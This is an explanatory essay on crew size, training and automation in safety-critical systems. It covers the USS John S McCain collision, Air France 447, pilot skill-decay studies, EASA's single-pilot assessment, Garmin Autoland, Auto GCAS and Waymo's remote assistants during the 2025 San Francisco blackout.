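The NTSB and the U.S. Navy each reconstructed the McCain collision. The NTSB published its account in *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC*, and the boating magazine PassageMaker reprinted the report's 27 findings. The Navy completed its *USS Fitzgerald and USS John S McCain Collision Reports* in October 2017.

Before dawn on 21 August 2017, the McCain was overtaking the tanker Alnic MC in one of the world's busiest shipping lanes. Sailors steered the destroyer and set its speed from touchscreens on a two-seat console, with the helmsman in one seat and the lee helmsman, who could take over the throttles, in the other. Sailors at other stations could also take control of the steering, including at aft steering, near the stern.

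About 45 minutes earlier, the captain had ordered the steering into a backup manual mode. According to Gizmodo, he thought it gave a more direct connection to the steering, and his crew were more comfortable with it. The mode also removed a safeguard on transferring control, so one station could take the steering from another unilaterally.

At 5.19 a.m. the captain saw that the helmsman was struggling to hold the course and adjust the speed at the same time. He ordered the lee helmsman to take over speed control. Nobody had planned this change or discussed it at the previous day's briefing.

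| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5:20:39 | The lee helm takes the steering by mistake, and the rudders move to the centre |
| 5:20:47 | The lee helm takes the throttle for the left propeller |
| About 5:21 | The helmsman reports that he has lost steering; the tanker is about 580 yards away |
| 5:22:04 | The lee helm takes the throttle for the right propeller, without linking the two |
| 5:22:07 | On the captain's order to slow down, the lee helmsman slows only the left propeller |
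| 5:23:01 to 5:23:27 | The steering passes to aft steering, back to the helm, and to aft steering again |
| 5:23:24 | The lee helmsman matches the two throttles |
| 5:23:44 | The ship has almost stopped turning |
| 5:23:58 | The tanker's bow strikes the destroyer's left side |

The steering never failed. The helmsman had been holding the rudders slightly to the right against a current. When steering control moved to the lee helm, the rudders centred and the ship began to drift left, while the helmsman's controls had no effect. The right propeller, still turning at full speed, then pushed the ship further left. One of the transfers to aft steering made things worse because the rudder setting there was 33 degrees to the left and the sailor at the station had not checked it.

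The tanker's bow tore a 28-foot hole in the hull. A sleeping compartment flooded, probably in less than a minute, and all ten sailors who died were in it.

The console had an emergency button that would have returned the steering to manual control. The NTSB concluded that the crew would probably have avoided the collision if they had pressed it when they thought the steering had failed. They had almost three minutes between that moment and the collision, far longer than Rafaela Vasquez had in Tempe. But the sailors and officers on the bridge misunderstood what had gone wrong and used the time responding to a steering failure that had not happened.

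### Missing people, unprepared people or poor controls?

The McCain's bridge had enough people. The captain and the executive officer were there, two extra people had joined the watch an hour earlier to help with navigation and traffic, and four different sailors handled the steering and speed controls in the last minutes before the collision. The trouble started when a second sailor was given part of an overloaded helmsman's job. The idea was sensible, and it would have worked if those involved had known how to divide the controls.

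In its 27 findings, the NTSB never blamed the size of the destroyer's crew. The tanker was the only ship with an undermanned bridge, by its owner's standards, and the NTSB thought that extra people there would probably not have changed the outcome.

The McCain did lack one team on watch, the one with special qualifications in navigation and ship handling that the Navy uses for entering port. The captain had scheduled the team for 6 a.m., although three senior officers had recommended calling it earlier. The U.S. Navy thought a collision would have been unlikely if he had taken their advice. So better-prepared people might well have prevented the collision, but they were already aboard and were not on the bridge because of the captain's timing.

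The evidence for poor preparation is much stronger. Several of the sailors handling the steering were on loan from the cruiser USS Antietam, which had significantly different steering controls, and the Navy had not trained them properly on the McCain's. Even the most senior officer responsible for the crew's training standards did not fully understand how to transfer steering between stations, and the written procedures on the bridge did not explain it. The NTSB found that the probable cause of the collision was the Navy's ineffective oversight of the ship, which led to insufficient training and inadequate procedures.

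Poor design made the sailors' mistakes more likely. Task & Purpose reports that the NTSB called the separate transfer of each propeller's throttle "unnecessarily complex". With a pair of physical levers, the lee helmsman could have felt that one was further forward than the other, but the touchscreen gave him no such cue. The design also let one station take the steering without the other's consent in the mode the captain had chosen.

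It is hard to say whether training or design mattered more, because better training could have made up for the design, and better design for the lack of training. A sailor who knew about the emergency button could probably have prevented the collision, even with the same screens. A system that required both stations to agree might have prevented the first mistake, even with the same crew. Adding another untrained person at the console would not have fixed either problem. Of the six parts of readiness, the bridge crew had presence, time and authority but lacked competence and information, and fatigue had weakened their attention.

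Fatigue is the best argument for linking the collision to the smaller crews. The NTSB found that the watch, and the lee helmsman in particular, were acutely tired. GAO reported in 2021 that the Navy's wider reviews of its 2017 accidents had found that overwork contributed to them. GAO's *Navy Readiness* (2024) states that crew shortages contributed to that year's fatal collisions. That is plausible, since sailors on a short-handed ship work longer and sleep less, and the ship may have to borrow sailors who do not know its equipment. But neither inquiry found that a shortage caused the McCain's tired watch or its use of borrowed sailors, and poor scheduling can also deprive a full crew of sleep.

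Across the fleet as a whole, though, the evidence is strongest for a shortage of people. Counts of sailors, long hours and officers' own accounts all support this. The shortage of skills is real but harder to measure. The Navy tracks "fill", the number of people aboard, and "fit", whether they have the right skills and experience, but in 2024 GAO found that the data behind these measures were not sufficiently reliable. A ship can have every position filled and still be unready if the sailors came from a different class of ship, as the McCain's case showed. The two shortages also make each other worse, because experienced sailors who are covering for missing colleagues have less time to teach newcomers.

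### What the Navy changed

The controls were the easiest thing to fix. After the collision, the Navy surveyed its crews, who overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls. USNI News (2019) reported that the Navy would start putting physical throttles and a traditional helm back into its destroyers within 18 to 24 months. Rear Admiral Bill Galinis, who ran the Navy's ship programmes, called the old system "overly complex", according to the Washington Examiner's *Navy to remove touchscreen controls from destroyers*. The crews' preference is weaker evidence than a measured fall in errors, but it agrees with the NTSB's findings.

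The Navy also issued a fatigue policy in November 2017 that set a minimum of seven hours' sleep and a maximum working day of 12 hours. In GAO's survey three years later, an estimated 88% of officers had worked without the 12-hour limit. Many captains could not have followed the policy without leaving work undone.

The Navy then revised the standards behind its crew calculations and began to count work in port. This raised a destroyer's required crew by 32 sailors, or about 10%. The higher requirement did not itself add sailors to ships, and the 16% shortage of late 2023 came after the change.

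The Navy had carried out four of GAO's eight 2021 recommendations by October 2023, and the other four were still open in January 2026. GAO reports that the Navy expects to have a plan for managing fatigue by September 2027 and to finish developing better mattresses by September 2028. Sailors had named uncomfortable mattresses as the second-largest cause of poor sleep, after workload.

### Where smaller crews have worked

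The tanker that collided with the McCain is a good argument for smaller crews. NTSB's *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight* gives the McCain's crew as 280 and the tanker's as 24, although the tanker was the longer ship. Twenty-four people can run a large modern tanker because its work is limited and predictable. It carries cargo between ports and does not have to operate weapons or keep fighting after a hit.

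A warship's crew also has to cope with damage. The McCain had three emergency repair stations, each needing about 20 trained people. After the collision, its sailors fought flooding in several compartments at once and spent about an hour cutting one trapped man out of his bunk. A crew sized for routine sailing could easily have been too small for this work. A study of normal workload will tend to undercount the sailors needed for emergencies, because they can look idle on a quiet day.

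The Navy had a reasonable case for trying smaller crews. Its officials pointed out that cruisers and destroyers had long operated with fewer sailors than the formula required. GAO's *Military Personnel* (2003) had also encouraged smaller crews, but it wanted the Navy to achieve them by designing ships around the people who would run them and by adopting labour-saving technology. Of the four ship programmes it reviewed, only one, for a new destroyer, had emphasised that approach. The approach removes tasks before it removes the sailors who do them, which lengthening the working week on paper does not do.

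The Littoral Combat Ship has also done useful work with a small crew in less demanding roles. It has carried US Coast Guard teams on law enforcement patrols, and some of the ships now hunt mines. In these roles the crew can rely on specialists who come aboard for the mission and on maintenance teams from shore.

Some officials now want to remove the crew altogether. In September 2026 a leader of the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, said the Navy must start cancelling crewed programs, according to *Navy must ‘start killing manned programs,’ defense official says* (Seck, 2026). An uncrewed ship has no tired helmsman, and losing one need not kill ten sailors. But it also has nobody aboard to repair a pump at sea, so its designers would have to make the machinery last between port visits or accept that the ship will sometimes break down.

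## Airline pilots and the proposal to fly with one

Large airliners carry at least two pilots, although an autopilot does most of the flying. Manufacturers have proposed letting one pilot sleep during cruise while the other flies alone. Whether that would be safe depends partly on how well pilots cope when the automation suddenly stops, as it did on Air France flight 447 in 2009. Like the McCain's bridge crew, the pilots of flight 447 misunderstood what had gone wrong, but they had about one minute to correct it, compared with three for the McCain's crew.

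### The loss of Air France 447

The Airbus A330 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris on the evening of 31 May with 216 passengers and 12 crew, including three pilots so that they could take turns to rest. Shortly after 2 a.m. Universal Time, the captain left the cockpit to sleep, and two copilots stayed at the controls. The one flying the aircraft was 32 and had 2,936 flying hours. The other was 37 and had 6,547. A few minutes later, the aircraft crashed into the Atlantic, killing everyone on board. Searchers found the flight recorders on the seabed almost two years later, and BEA, the French air accident investigation bureau, published its final report in July 2012.

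An airliner measures its airspeed with pitot probes, small tubes that face the oncoming air. At 2:10:05 the speed readings began to disagree, probably because ice crystals had blocked the probes. The autopilot disconnected, followed by the automatic thrust control. The flight controls also switched to a backup mode called alternate law, which lacks the software protection that normally keeps pilots from stalling the aircraft. An aircraft stalls when air meets its wings at too steep an angle for them to hold it up.

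| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:10:05 | The autopilot disconnects; the pilot flying takes the controls and pulls the nose up |
| 2:10:16 | The other copilot says that they have lost the speeds |
| 2:10:36 | The left-hand speed display works again; the aircraft is near 37,000 feet and climbing |
| 2:10:51 | The stall warning starts and sounds for 54 seconds; the pilot flying sets full thrust and keeps pulling the nose up |
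| About 2:11:42 | The captain returns; the aircraft is falling at about 10,000 feet a minute, and the stall warning stops |
| About 2:12:17 | The pilot flying lowers the nose; the speed readings return, and so does the stall warning |
| 2:14:28 | The recording ends |

The pilots needed only to set a suitable pitch and thrust, as the procedure for unreliable airspeed required. In that first failure, no speed display was wrong for more than about a minute. But the pilot flying raised the nose to 11 degrees within ten seconds, and the aircraft climbed 3,000 feet and lost speed. His colleague noticed the climb and asked him several times to descend. The pilot flying lowered the nose partway, then raised it again, which set off the long stall warning. BEA found that the aircraft left the range in which it could fly safely less than a minute after the autopilot disconnected. By holding the nose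 up after that, the pilot flying made recovery uncertain and perhaps impossible.

The design of the stall warning made things worse. Below 60 knots, the computers rejected readings of the angle between the wings and the air, which silenced the warning. The warning therefore stopped when the stall was deepest and came back when the pilot flying lowered the nose, which was the correct response to a stall.

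### Two pilots, neither of them prepared

Both copilots had practised flying with unreliable airspeed in a simulator a few months earlier, but at low altitude and without the stream of failure messages they saw over the Atlantic. Neither had trained at high altitude in that procedure or in flying by hand, which requires small, precise inputs there. Ordinary work gave them little practice either. The pilot flying had logged 368 hours in the previous six months but only 16 landings.

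They also lacked information. The aircraft displayed no message that the speed readings disagreed. The flight director, a pair of bars on the main display that show a pilot where to steer, vanished and reappeared several times, and at times it showed a nose-up command. An altitude alert sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the long stall warning. Neither copilot mentioned the stall warning. BEA thought they might not have recognised it in the noise, or might have dismissed it as false. The pilot flying may have believed the aircraft was going too fast.

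There is a good case that equipment was the root cause of the accident. Airbus and Air France had already decided to replace this model of probe, and Air France had modified its first aircraft the day before the flight. European regulators had considered the icing problem and chosen not to require the change. Better probes might have kept the readings working, and then nobody would have had to take over.

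The investigators also found similar responses in earlier cases where airliners lost their speed readings in cruise. Those crews had never applied the emergency manoeuvre either, and they had often doubted the stall warning. They survived, so the sustained pull on the controls, rather than the skipped procedure, seems to set flight 447 apart. BEA nevertheless concluded that the fault lay partly in the industry's safety model, which assumed that pilots would first steady the aircraft and then quickly identify the problem. A startled crew can fail at both at once. In the terms of the earlier formula, the analysts had assumed a low *q* for a task that the pilots had never practised in the conditions where it would arise.

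The accident doesn't settle whether two pilots are better than one. The second copilot saw the climb, and BEA judged his corrections imprecise but sufficient for the first few seconds, so the cross-check partly worked. He then turned back to the failure messages and tried to call the captain, who arrived about 90 seconds after the autopilot disconnected. By then the aircraft had stalled, and the captain had to work out what was happening from colleagues who did not know. This is directly relevant to any plan that relies on fetching a resting pilot.

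### Which flying skills fade

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator. The pilots averaged 17,844 flying hours, mostly in highly automated aircraft. Only two said they ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director switched off.

The pilots had mostly kept their manual flying skills. While arriving at the airport on autopilot, they missed 8% of their assigned speeds by more than 10 knots. When they flew by hand on basic instruments, they missed 15% by that much, but the difference could have been due to chance, and they hardly ever strayed off course.

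The pilots did much worse at the thinking that goes with flying by hand. The researchers took away the flight management computer, which stores the route and guides the aircraft along it, and asked the pilots to navigate by radio beacons. All of them had learned to do this, but none still practised it. Only one of the 16 got through the arrival, the approach and an abandoned landing without a significant error. Three descended below the minimum altitude, and six flew the wrong heading after giving up the landing. They could still tune the radios, but they failed to keep checking the chart, work out where they were and decide what came next.

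One test closely resembled flight 447. The researchers blocked the simulated probes so that every speed display in the cockpit gave a false reading. All 16 pilots said something was wrong, and 15 eventually diagnosed the fault, but 15 also followed the false readings until the stall warning went off. Fourteen then lowered the nose, as the pilot of flight 447 should have done. Half the pilots had at most two stall warnings before they sorted out the problem, and the rest had between four and 13.

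About every two minutes during the normal parts of the session, an experimenter asked the pilots what they were thinking about. Pilots whose minds wandered more from the flight tended to have more stall warnings (correlation 0.76) and make more navigation errors (0.56). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots keep their mental skills if they actively follow what the automation is doing, and lose them if they "set it and forget it". That is plausible, but the study had only 16 volunteers and did not follow them over time, so it is equally possible that some people are both more distractible and worse at diagnosis. Pilots who said they practised puzzling instrument failures in training did no better, perhaps because airlines rehearse the same few failures.

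The copilot in this experiment was playing a role, carrying out instructions but not pointing out problems or suggesting solutions. The results therefore apply to a pilot who is effectively alone. The study did not test normal crews, which might have caught some of the errors.

German researchers got a less reassuring result on manual flying skills. For *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots*, Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues had an airline schedule 57 of its pilots for a simulated approach in the early morning. Nearly all were chosen at random, which kept confident volunteers from dominating the sample. Partway through, the autopilot failed and the pilots had to land by hand on basic instruments.

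| | Long-haul captains | Short-haul first officers |
|---|---|---|
| Pilots tested | 27 | 30 |
| Average flying hours | 15,020 | 3,374 |
| Average landings in the past 30 days | 3.4 | 16.6 |
| Strayed outside the licensing limits | 7 (26%) | 2 (7%) |

The captains had over four times the experience and failed about four times as often. But they were 20 years older on average and flew a much heavier aircraft, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of practice. *Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hoermann, 2016) addressed part of this problem by testing 126 pilots in four groups, with captains and first officers from both long-haul and short-haul fleets. Fleet was the strongest predictor of accuracy, and recent practice mattered significantly more than total experience or time since flight school.

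These results conflict less with the American ones than they seem to. Casner and colleagues recorded a course error only when the needle reached the end of its scale, whereas the German limit was much smaller. The American study also had no comparison group of pilots who landed every day. Both sets of findings are consistent with the idea that pilots who rarely fly by hand become less precise but seldom lose control in routine conditions.

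Later work has looked at pilots who stopped flying altogether. *Cognitive Skill Degradation* (Lubold, Finseth and colleagues, 2024), from a project sponsored by the US Federal Aviation Administration, compared eight current airline pilots with eight who had last flown six to 12 months earlier and eight who had been away for one to two years. Each flew a simulated trip from Phoenix to Los Angeles. Knowledge of the automation seemed to fade most, including what the flight management system does and how it interacts with the autopilot. Knowledge of engines, basic flight controls, standard flight profiles and local conditions, such as the terrain around Phoenix, held up. The pilots' ability to collect information, put it together and make estimates declined more than their ability to plan, predict and communicate.

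Those groups are too small to support firm rankings, and time away from work is different from time spent watching an autopilot. Half of the 24 pilots had trouble programming a holding pattern, and current pilots struggled with it as much as the others. Still, the study adds to Bainbridge's argument that operators can forget how to do the job without automation, because it suggests that their skill in using the automation may fade even sooner.

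Pilots are also poor judges of their own decline. *Diminishing Skills?* (Gillen, 2010) found that 30 airline pilots performed below the US standard for an airline licence when they flew five basic instrument manoeuvres without automation. According to Haslbeck and colleagues, these pilots had rated their skills higher than their performance justified. Lubold and colleagues also noticed gaps between what pilots thought they had done and what they had done, and recommend teaching self-assessment as a skill.

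More practice is the obvious remedy, but many airlines discourage it. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) describes a survey of just over 20 airlines, 30% of which had limited knowledge of how well their pilots could fly by hand. Respondents wrote that pilots avoid practising on real flights for fear of triggering an alert in the airline's data monitoring, and that less experienced pilots practise least. All the European airlines said they trained hand flying both in simulators and on normal flights. The answers came from training managers and chief pilots, who have some reason to report favourably on their own programmes.

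### One pilot awake and one asleep

European rules require two pilots on commercial flights in any turbojet aircraft and in any aircraft with more than nine passenger seats. Under the manufacturers' proposal, called extended minimum-crew operations, two pilots would still be at the controls for take-off and landing. During cruise, one would fly alone with the autopilot engaged while the other slept. The pilot flying would wake the other if anything complicated came up. This might reduce the number of pilots needed on long-haul flights that now carry extra pilots so that the crew can rest. A later step, single-pilot operations, could have one pilot fly alone from take-off to landing.

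EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, had Dutch and German aerospace researchers assess whether flying with one pilot would be as safe as flying with two. *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) draws on interviews with manufacturers, a large survey of pilots, existing research, and experiments in A320 and A350 simulators. In the version the researchers tested, one pilot was away from the cockpit for 150 minutes at a time.

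The manufacturers argue that automation already handles long stretches of cruise, and that better systems, procedures and training can cover the rest. The researchers assumed that suitable aircraft would steer themselves away from other traffic and start an emergency descent if the cabin lost pressure. Manufacturers also said they would fit systems to detect an incapacitated pilot. Extra sleep could improve safety, since fatigue is already a problem for two-pilot crews, but the researchers could not determine whether pilots would be better rested.

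The proposal is also less radical than it sounds, because European guidance already lets one of two pilots nap for up to 45 minutes in cruise, followed by 20 minutes to wake up properly. Supporters can fairly ask why one pilot may fly alone for that long but not for two and a half hours. Part of the answer is that a longer stretch gives more time for something to go wrong and for the remaining pilot to tire.

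The researchers thought the financial case looked weak. They expected new costs for equipment, procedures and training. They expected savings only if regulators also changed the limits on pilots' working hours, and they found no sign that regulators planned to do so.

### The hazards of flying alone

**Incapacity.** A pilot can faint or have a stroke, but can also become confused or drowsy without obvious signs. In an older experiment that simulated this subtle kind of incapacity, the other pilot took 90 seconds on average to notice, and four minutes at worst. Rutten and colleagues found no instrument that could do as well. Cameras may struggle with sunglasses and poor light, and software that looks for unusual inputs doesn't work in cruise, when pilots may make no inputs for long periods. One suggestion is for cabin crew to check on the pilot every 15 minutes. If the pilot fell ill at a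 random moment, the next check would come seven and a half minutes later on average, five times the other pilot's average in the experiment. Cargo flights may have no cabin crew at all.

**Fatigue.** In the simulator, 80% of the crews reported high fatigue while one pilot was flying alone. Several pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep, and they found the long quiet stretches boring. They were doing the monitoring job that Bainbridge described, but without a colleague to talk to. A pilot who nods off while flying alone has nobody beside them to notice, because the only other pilot is taking a planned sleep break.

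People think poorly just after waking, a state called sleep inertia that research suggests can last up to 35 minutes. The proposed procedure would therefore keep the woken pilot away from the controls and from decisions for a fixed period. Most participants found this hard to obey, and several called it unrealistic, particularly if the sleeper was the captain. Crews handled a simulated engine fire as well after an interrupted rest as they did normally, which supports the proposal. But the experiment was small, and the rested pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire began.

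Some emergencies leave no time for any of this. After a sudden loss of cabin pressure at 35,000 feet, a person can typically act usefully for only 15 to 30 seconds. In that time the sleeping pilot would have to wake, understand what was happening and put on a mask.

Pilots normally cross-check each other's decisions and actions. In one test, a pilot dealing with a sick passenger chose the wrong airport to divert to, and nobody corrected the error until the second pilot returned and they reviewed the decision together. Software can check predictable tasks, such as whether a number is within range, but the researchers identified no technical or procedural substitute for the other checks. This gap is more worrying because the skills that faded most in the Boeing 747 experiment (noticing, interpreting and deciding) are the ones a second pilot is best placed to check.

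Toilet breaks are also an obstacle. Healthy pilots go a little more than two hours between them, which is less than the planned 150 minutes. A pilot who cannot wait has to leave the controls to somebody who has just woken up.

### What the study concluded, and where the proposal stands

In June 2025 Rutten and colleagues concluded that an equal level of safety "can currently not be demonstrated". EASA accepted this conclusion but added that it uses current cockpits as its reference.

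The study found that the safety of flying with one pilot had not been demonstrated, which is weaker than finding it dangerous. The experiments were small, and manufacturers withheld details of the systems they intended to rely on, so the researchers could not judge how well those systems would work. A different cockpit might prove safe enough. Still, whoever wants to remove a safeguard should have to show that doing so is safe, and a manufacturer that keeps its evidence private cannot expect a regulator to count it. Two pilots can fail together, as Flight 447 shows, but the researchers were right to judge the proposal by whether one pilot would fail more often.

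The agency had expected the result. *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030* (Goytia, 2025) reported that by January 2025 the agency had already moved its decision from 2027 to 2030. After the study, it paused the work, AIN reported in *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research* (2025). The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told FLYER that the idea had stalled for the time being. AFM.aero's *European Regulator Halts Single Pilot Certification Efforts Amid Safety and Technology Concerns* (2025) links the pause to strong opposition from pilots' unions and expects Airbus to continue its research. The unions have jobs at stake as well as safety, but the study's findings give the agency enough reason to pause even without union opposition.

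Under this timetable, European airlines in 2026 still need two pilots, and a decision is about four years away. Until then, the agency wants manufacturers to develop a "smart cockpit" that would reduce workload and monitor the pilots' alertness and health, and to prove it first on flights with two pilots. This order is sensible because a second pilot is still there if the system misses a drowsy one, and each miss adds to the evidence about how well the system works.

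### An aircraft that lands itself

Automation can still sometimes stand in for a missing pilot. Garmin, a maker of aircraft electronics, sells a system called Autoland for small aircraft. Once engaged, it takes full control, chooses an airport, sends air traffic control updates on its actions and lands. King Air Magazine reports that US regulators first certified it in 2020 and that more than 1,700 aircraft now carry it.

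Autoland was first used in a real emergency on 20 December 2025. A Beechcraft King Air B200, a twin-engined turboprop, had left Aspen, Colorado, with two pilots and no passengers when it suddenly lost cabin pressure. The pilot also lost contact with air traffic control, according to the US Federal Aviation Administration's statement in ABC News' *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use* (2025). Autoland flew the aircraft to Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport, near Denver, and landed it safely.

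Early reports that the pilot had passed out, which would have made this a perfect test, were wrong. The operator confirmed that both pilots stayed conscious and capable throughout, according to Aviation A2Z's *Garmin Autoland Lands Plane But Pilots Were Not Incapacitated* (2025). The two put on oxygen masks and decided to leave the system engaged, according to heise online's *Garmin Autoland lands King Air autonomously in emergency for the first time*. A later update to AVweb's *Garmin Autoland Safely Lands King Air After Pilot Incapacitation* describes the activation as a conscious decision by the crew.

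If Autoland switched itself on and the pilots let it continue, the flight tested everything an unconscious crew would have needed. If the pilots switched it on, the flight tested the flying and landing but not the system's ability to detect that nobody was in control. In either case, Autoland handled the rest of the flight while two qualified people watched. One success is weak evidence of reliability. It rules out, with 95% confidence, only a success rate below 5%, so confidence in Autoland has to come mainly from the tests done for its certification.

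### A jet that pulls up by itself

Some fighter jets have a system that takes control for a few seconds rather than for a whole landing. The US Air Force began using the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, on its F-16s in 2014. The system compares the jet's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. When the jet is about to reach the last point where it can still avoid the ground, the system rolls the wings level, pulls up and returns control to the pilot.

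The system is meant for pilots who have lost track of the ground or have passed out, which can happen in a hard turn when blood drains from the brain. In 2016 a student pilot lost consciousness this way over Arizona, and the system pulled the F-16 out of its dive. Training could not have prepared the student to recover the aircraft while unconscious, and an instructor in another aircraft could not have reached the controls.

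Auto GCAS reverses the roles in the earlier formula, so the machine corrects the person. Here *r* is the risk that the machine overrides a pilot who was right. Fighter pilots often fly low on purpose, and a system that kept pulling them up would be a nuisance and sometimes a danger. Auto GCAS keeps such interruptions rare by waiting until the last moment to act.

### Why these systems work, and how far that extends

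Auto GCAS and Autoland both have narrow tasks. Auto GCAS performs one manoeuvre, and Autoland lands one aircraft on one runway, without having to account for schedules, connecting passengers or where the airline keeps its mechanics. Both have triggers that are fairly easy to define, such as a path that leads into a hillside or a crew that no longer responds. Both also end with the aircraft out of danger, either climbing away from the ground or stopped on a runway. Auto GCAS exactly fits Bainbridge's advice that machines should handle failures that happen too fast for people. Autoland goes further, since it replaces a pilot for many minutes.

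By the same test, a machine might have done better than the crew of flight 447. The trigger was clear, because the computers had already detected that the airspeed readings disagreed. The right response was simple, and an aircraft can measure its pitch without pitot probes. Software that held a safe pitch and thrust for about a minute, until the readings came back, could probably have kept the aircraft flying. The designers had left this task to people because they expected people to do it well, not because a machine could never do it. But a narrow system helps only in emergencies that its response fits. Auto GCAS would not have helped flight 447, because it pulls up, which is the wrong response in a stall.

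Automation of this kind removes some of the hazards of the one-pilot proposal but does little about others. If the pilot flying collapsed, an airliner's autopilot could hold the aircraft steady until the sleeping pilot was ready to take over, and a version of Autoland built for airliners could land the aircraft if neither pilot responded. Automatic descent after a loss of cabin pressure is another such function. If manufacturers can prove that these functions work, the study's objection about total incapacity becomes much weaker.

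Subtle incapacity is harder to detect automatically because a confused pilot still presses buttons. Software that took control whenever a pilot did something unusual would soon override one who was right. Cross-checking a pilot's decisions is even harder to automate. The pilot who picked the wrong diversion airport was awake, responsive and in full control of a working aircraft, so neither Autoland nor Auto GCAS would have intervened. Catching that mistake requires understanding the weather, the runway, the patient and the fuel well enough to disagree with the pilot. More capable AI may eventually do this, but until someone demonstrates it in a cockpit, the check depends on the second pilot, who would be asleep under the proposal.

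## Waymo's remote assistants and the San Francisco blackout

Under the one-pilot proposal, the second pilot would be asleep a few steps from the controls, whereas the cars run by Waymo, the leading driverless taxi company in the United States, carry no operator. When a car needs help, it sends a request to remote assistants in distant offices, who serve the whole fleet. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco led to more requests than the assistants could answer promptly. Some cars stopped at dark junctions to wait for answers, and a few got in the way of emergency crews.

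### How a car gets an answer

Remote assistance is advice or information that a person elsewhere gives to a driverless vehicle without steering it. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, compares the job at Aurora, a driverless truck company, to that of a dispatcher who advises a human driver. Waymo rejects a similar comparison with aircraft dispatchers, who follow a flight from start to finish. Its assistants do not watch any particular car. Waymo's letter to Senator Edward Markey, published in the same collection as Aurora's, describes roughly these steps:

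1. The car's software meets an ambiguous situation and sends a request.
2. Waymo's system matches the request to a free assistant who holds a certificate for that kind of question.
3. The assistant answers the question or suggests a path.
4. The software checks the suggestion against current conditions, then follows, delays or rejects it.
5. The assistant goes back to the pool to wait for a request from another car.

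An exchange between a Waymo car and a remote assistant takes "a matter of seconds" on average. Some requests are simple, such as checking whether the car is clean, while others involve finding a way around an obstacle. One car waited to follow a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it. The car's software controls the steering and brakes throughout, and Waymo says the software resolves most of its questions before an assistant answers. The software has to avoid collisions by itself because no assistant could reply in time to prevent one.

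Waymo says it has never used remote driving. It has built a tool that lets an assistant move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph, but by February 2026 nobody had used it outside training. Tesla allows its remote staff to drive a car directly at up to 10 mph as a last resort.

The software therefore controls how the car moves, but in some situations a person decides when it can go. Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services, that cars requesting help with a dark traffic signal wait until an assistant has handled the request. A human is in the loop while the car waits, even though the software does not have to follow the assistant's advice.

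The job avoids some of the problems that Bainbridge described. Assistants handle short, real tasks throughout a shift rather than monitoring a screen for hours in case something goes wrong. This keeps them in practice, and they can log out when they are tired.

### Seventy people and three thousand cars

In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty worldwide at any given time and a fleet of 3,000 cars, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). That is one assistant for every 43 cars, although at any moment some of the cars are parked or charging. About half the assistants work in Arizona and Michigan and the other half in two cities in the Philippines. The 70 include a more experienced team, based entirely in the United States, that deals with collisions, police and towing.

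Every assistant needs a driving licence and a clean driving record, and must pass drug, colour vision and spatial recognition tests. Assistants in the Philippines hold Philippine licences, and Waymo trains them in the road rules of the places where its cars drive. Waymo tests assistants on each type of request before they handle it live, and recertifies them every six months. An assistant who makes a mistake loses the certificate until retrained. Waymo bans personal phones from the operations floor.

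Senator Edward J. Markey had sent questions to seven companies. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), his office's report on their answers, found that only Waymo used assistants overseas and that only Waymo had a large share of assistants without US licences. It also criticised differences in latency, the time a signal takes to travel between car and assistant. Average one-way latency ranged from about 100 to at least 300 milliseconds. Waymo's was 150 milliseconds for its US offices and 250 for those abroad.

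The concern about latency is less convincing because the assistants do not drive the cars. The report cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but it says nobody has established a dangerous level of delay for remote assistance. An assistant needs several seconds to look at the scene and reply, so an extra tenth of a second makes little difference.

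More importantly, the report found that all seven companies refused to disclose how often their assistants step in. Waymo called its figure a trade secret and said the raw number was "not material" to understanding how well its software performs. But outsiders need that number to judge whether 70 assistants are enough, along with how many requests arrive at the busiest times and how long each one takes.

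### The evening of 20 December 2025

A fire at a substation owned by PG&E, the local power company, cut electricity to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's software treats a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but it sometimes asked an assistant to confirm that the car could go. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, according to its *Autonomously navigating the real world*.

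Waymo's filing to the commission gives the company's account of the evening. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) adds text messages between the city's mayor and Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| From 12:00 p.m. | Signals start to go dark, and the cars have no notable trouble with them |
| About 3:00 p.m. | Waymo begins returning cars to the depot because some of its own buildings have lost power |
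| 4:00 p.m. | Waymo tells the San Francisco Chronicle that it is still serving the city |
| About 5:00 p.m. | Confirmation requests rise far above the usual level, and answers slow down |
| 5:46 p.m. | The mayor texts Mawakana that a car is blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire |
| About 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service and speeds up the return of its cars |
| 8:24 p.m. | Mawakana texts the mayor that all the locations are clear |

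Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the blackout area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. The county's transportation authority, SFCTA, mistakenly reported these stops as more than 1,500 stalled cars. The total also includes stops unrelated to dark signals, such as waits in ordinary traffic. More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. In at least 63 cases, someone had to come and move the car.

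At least three of the stopped cars hindered emergency services. They delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire.

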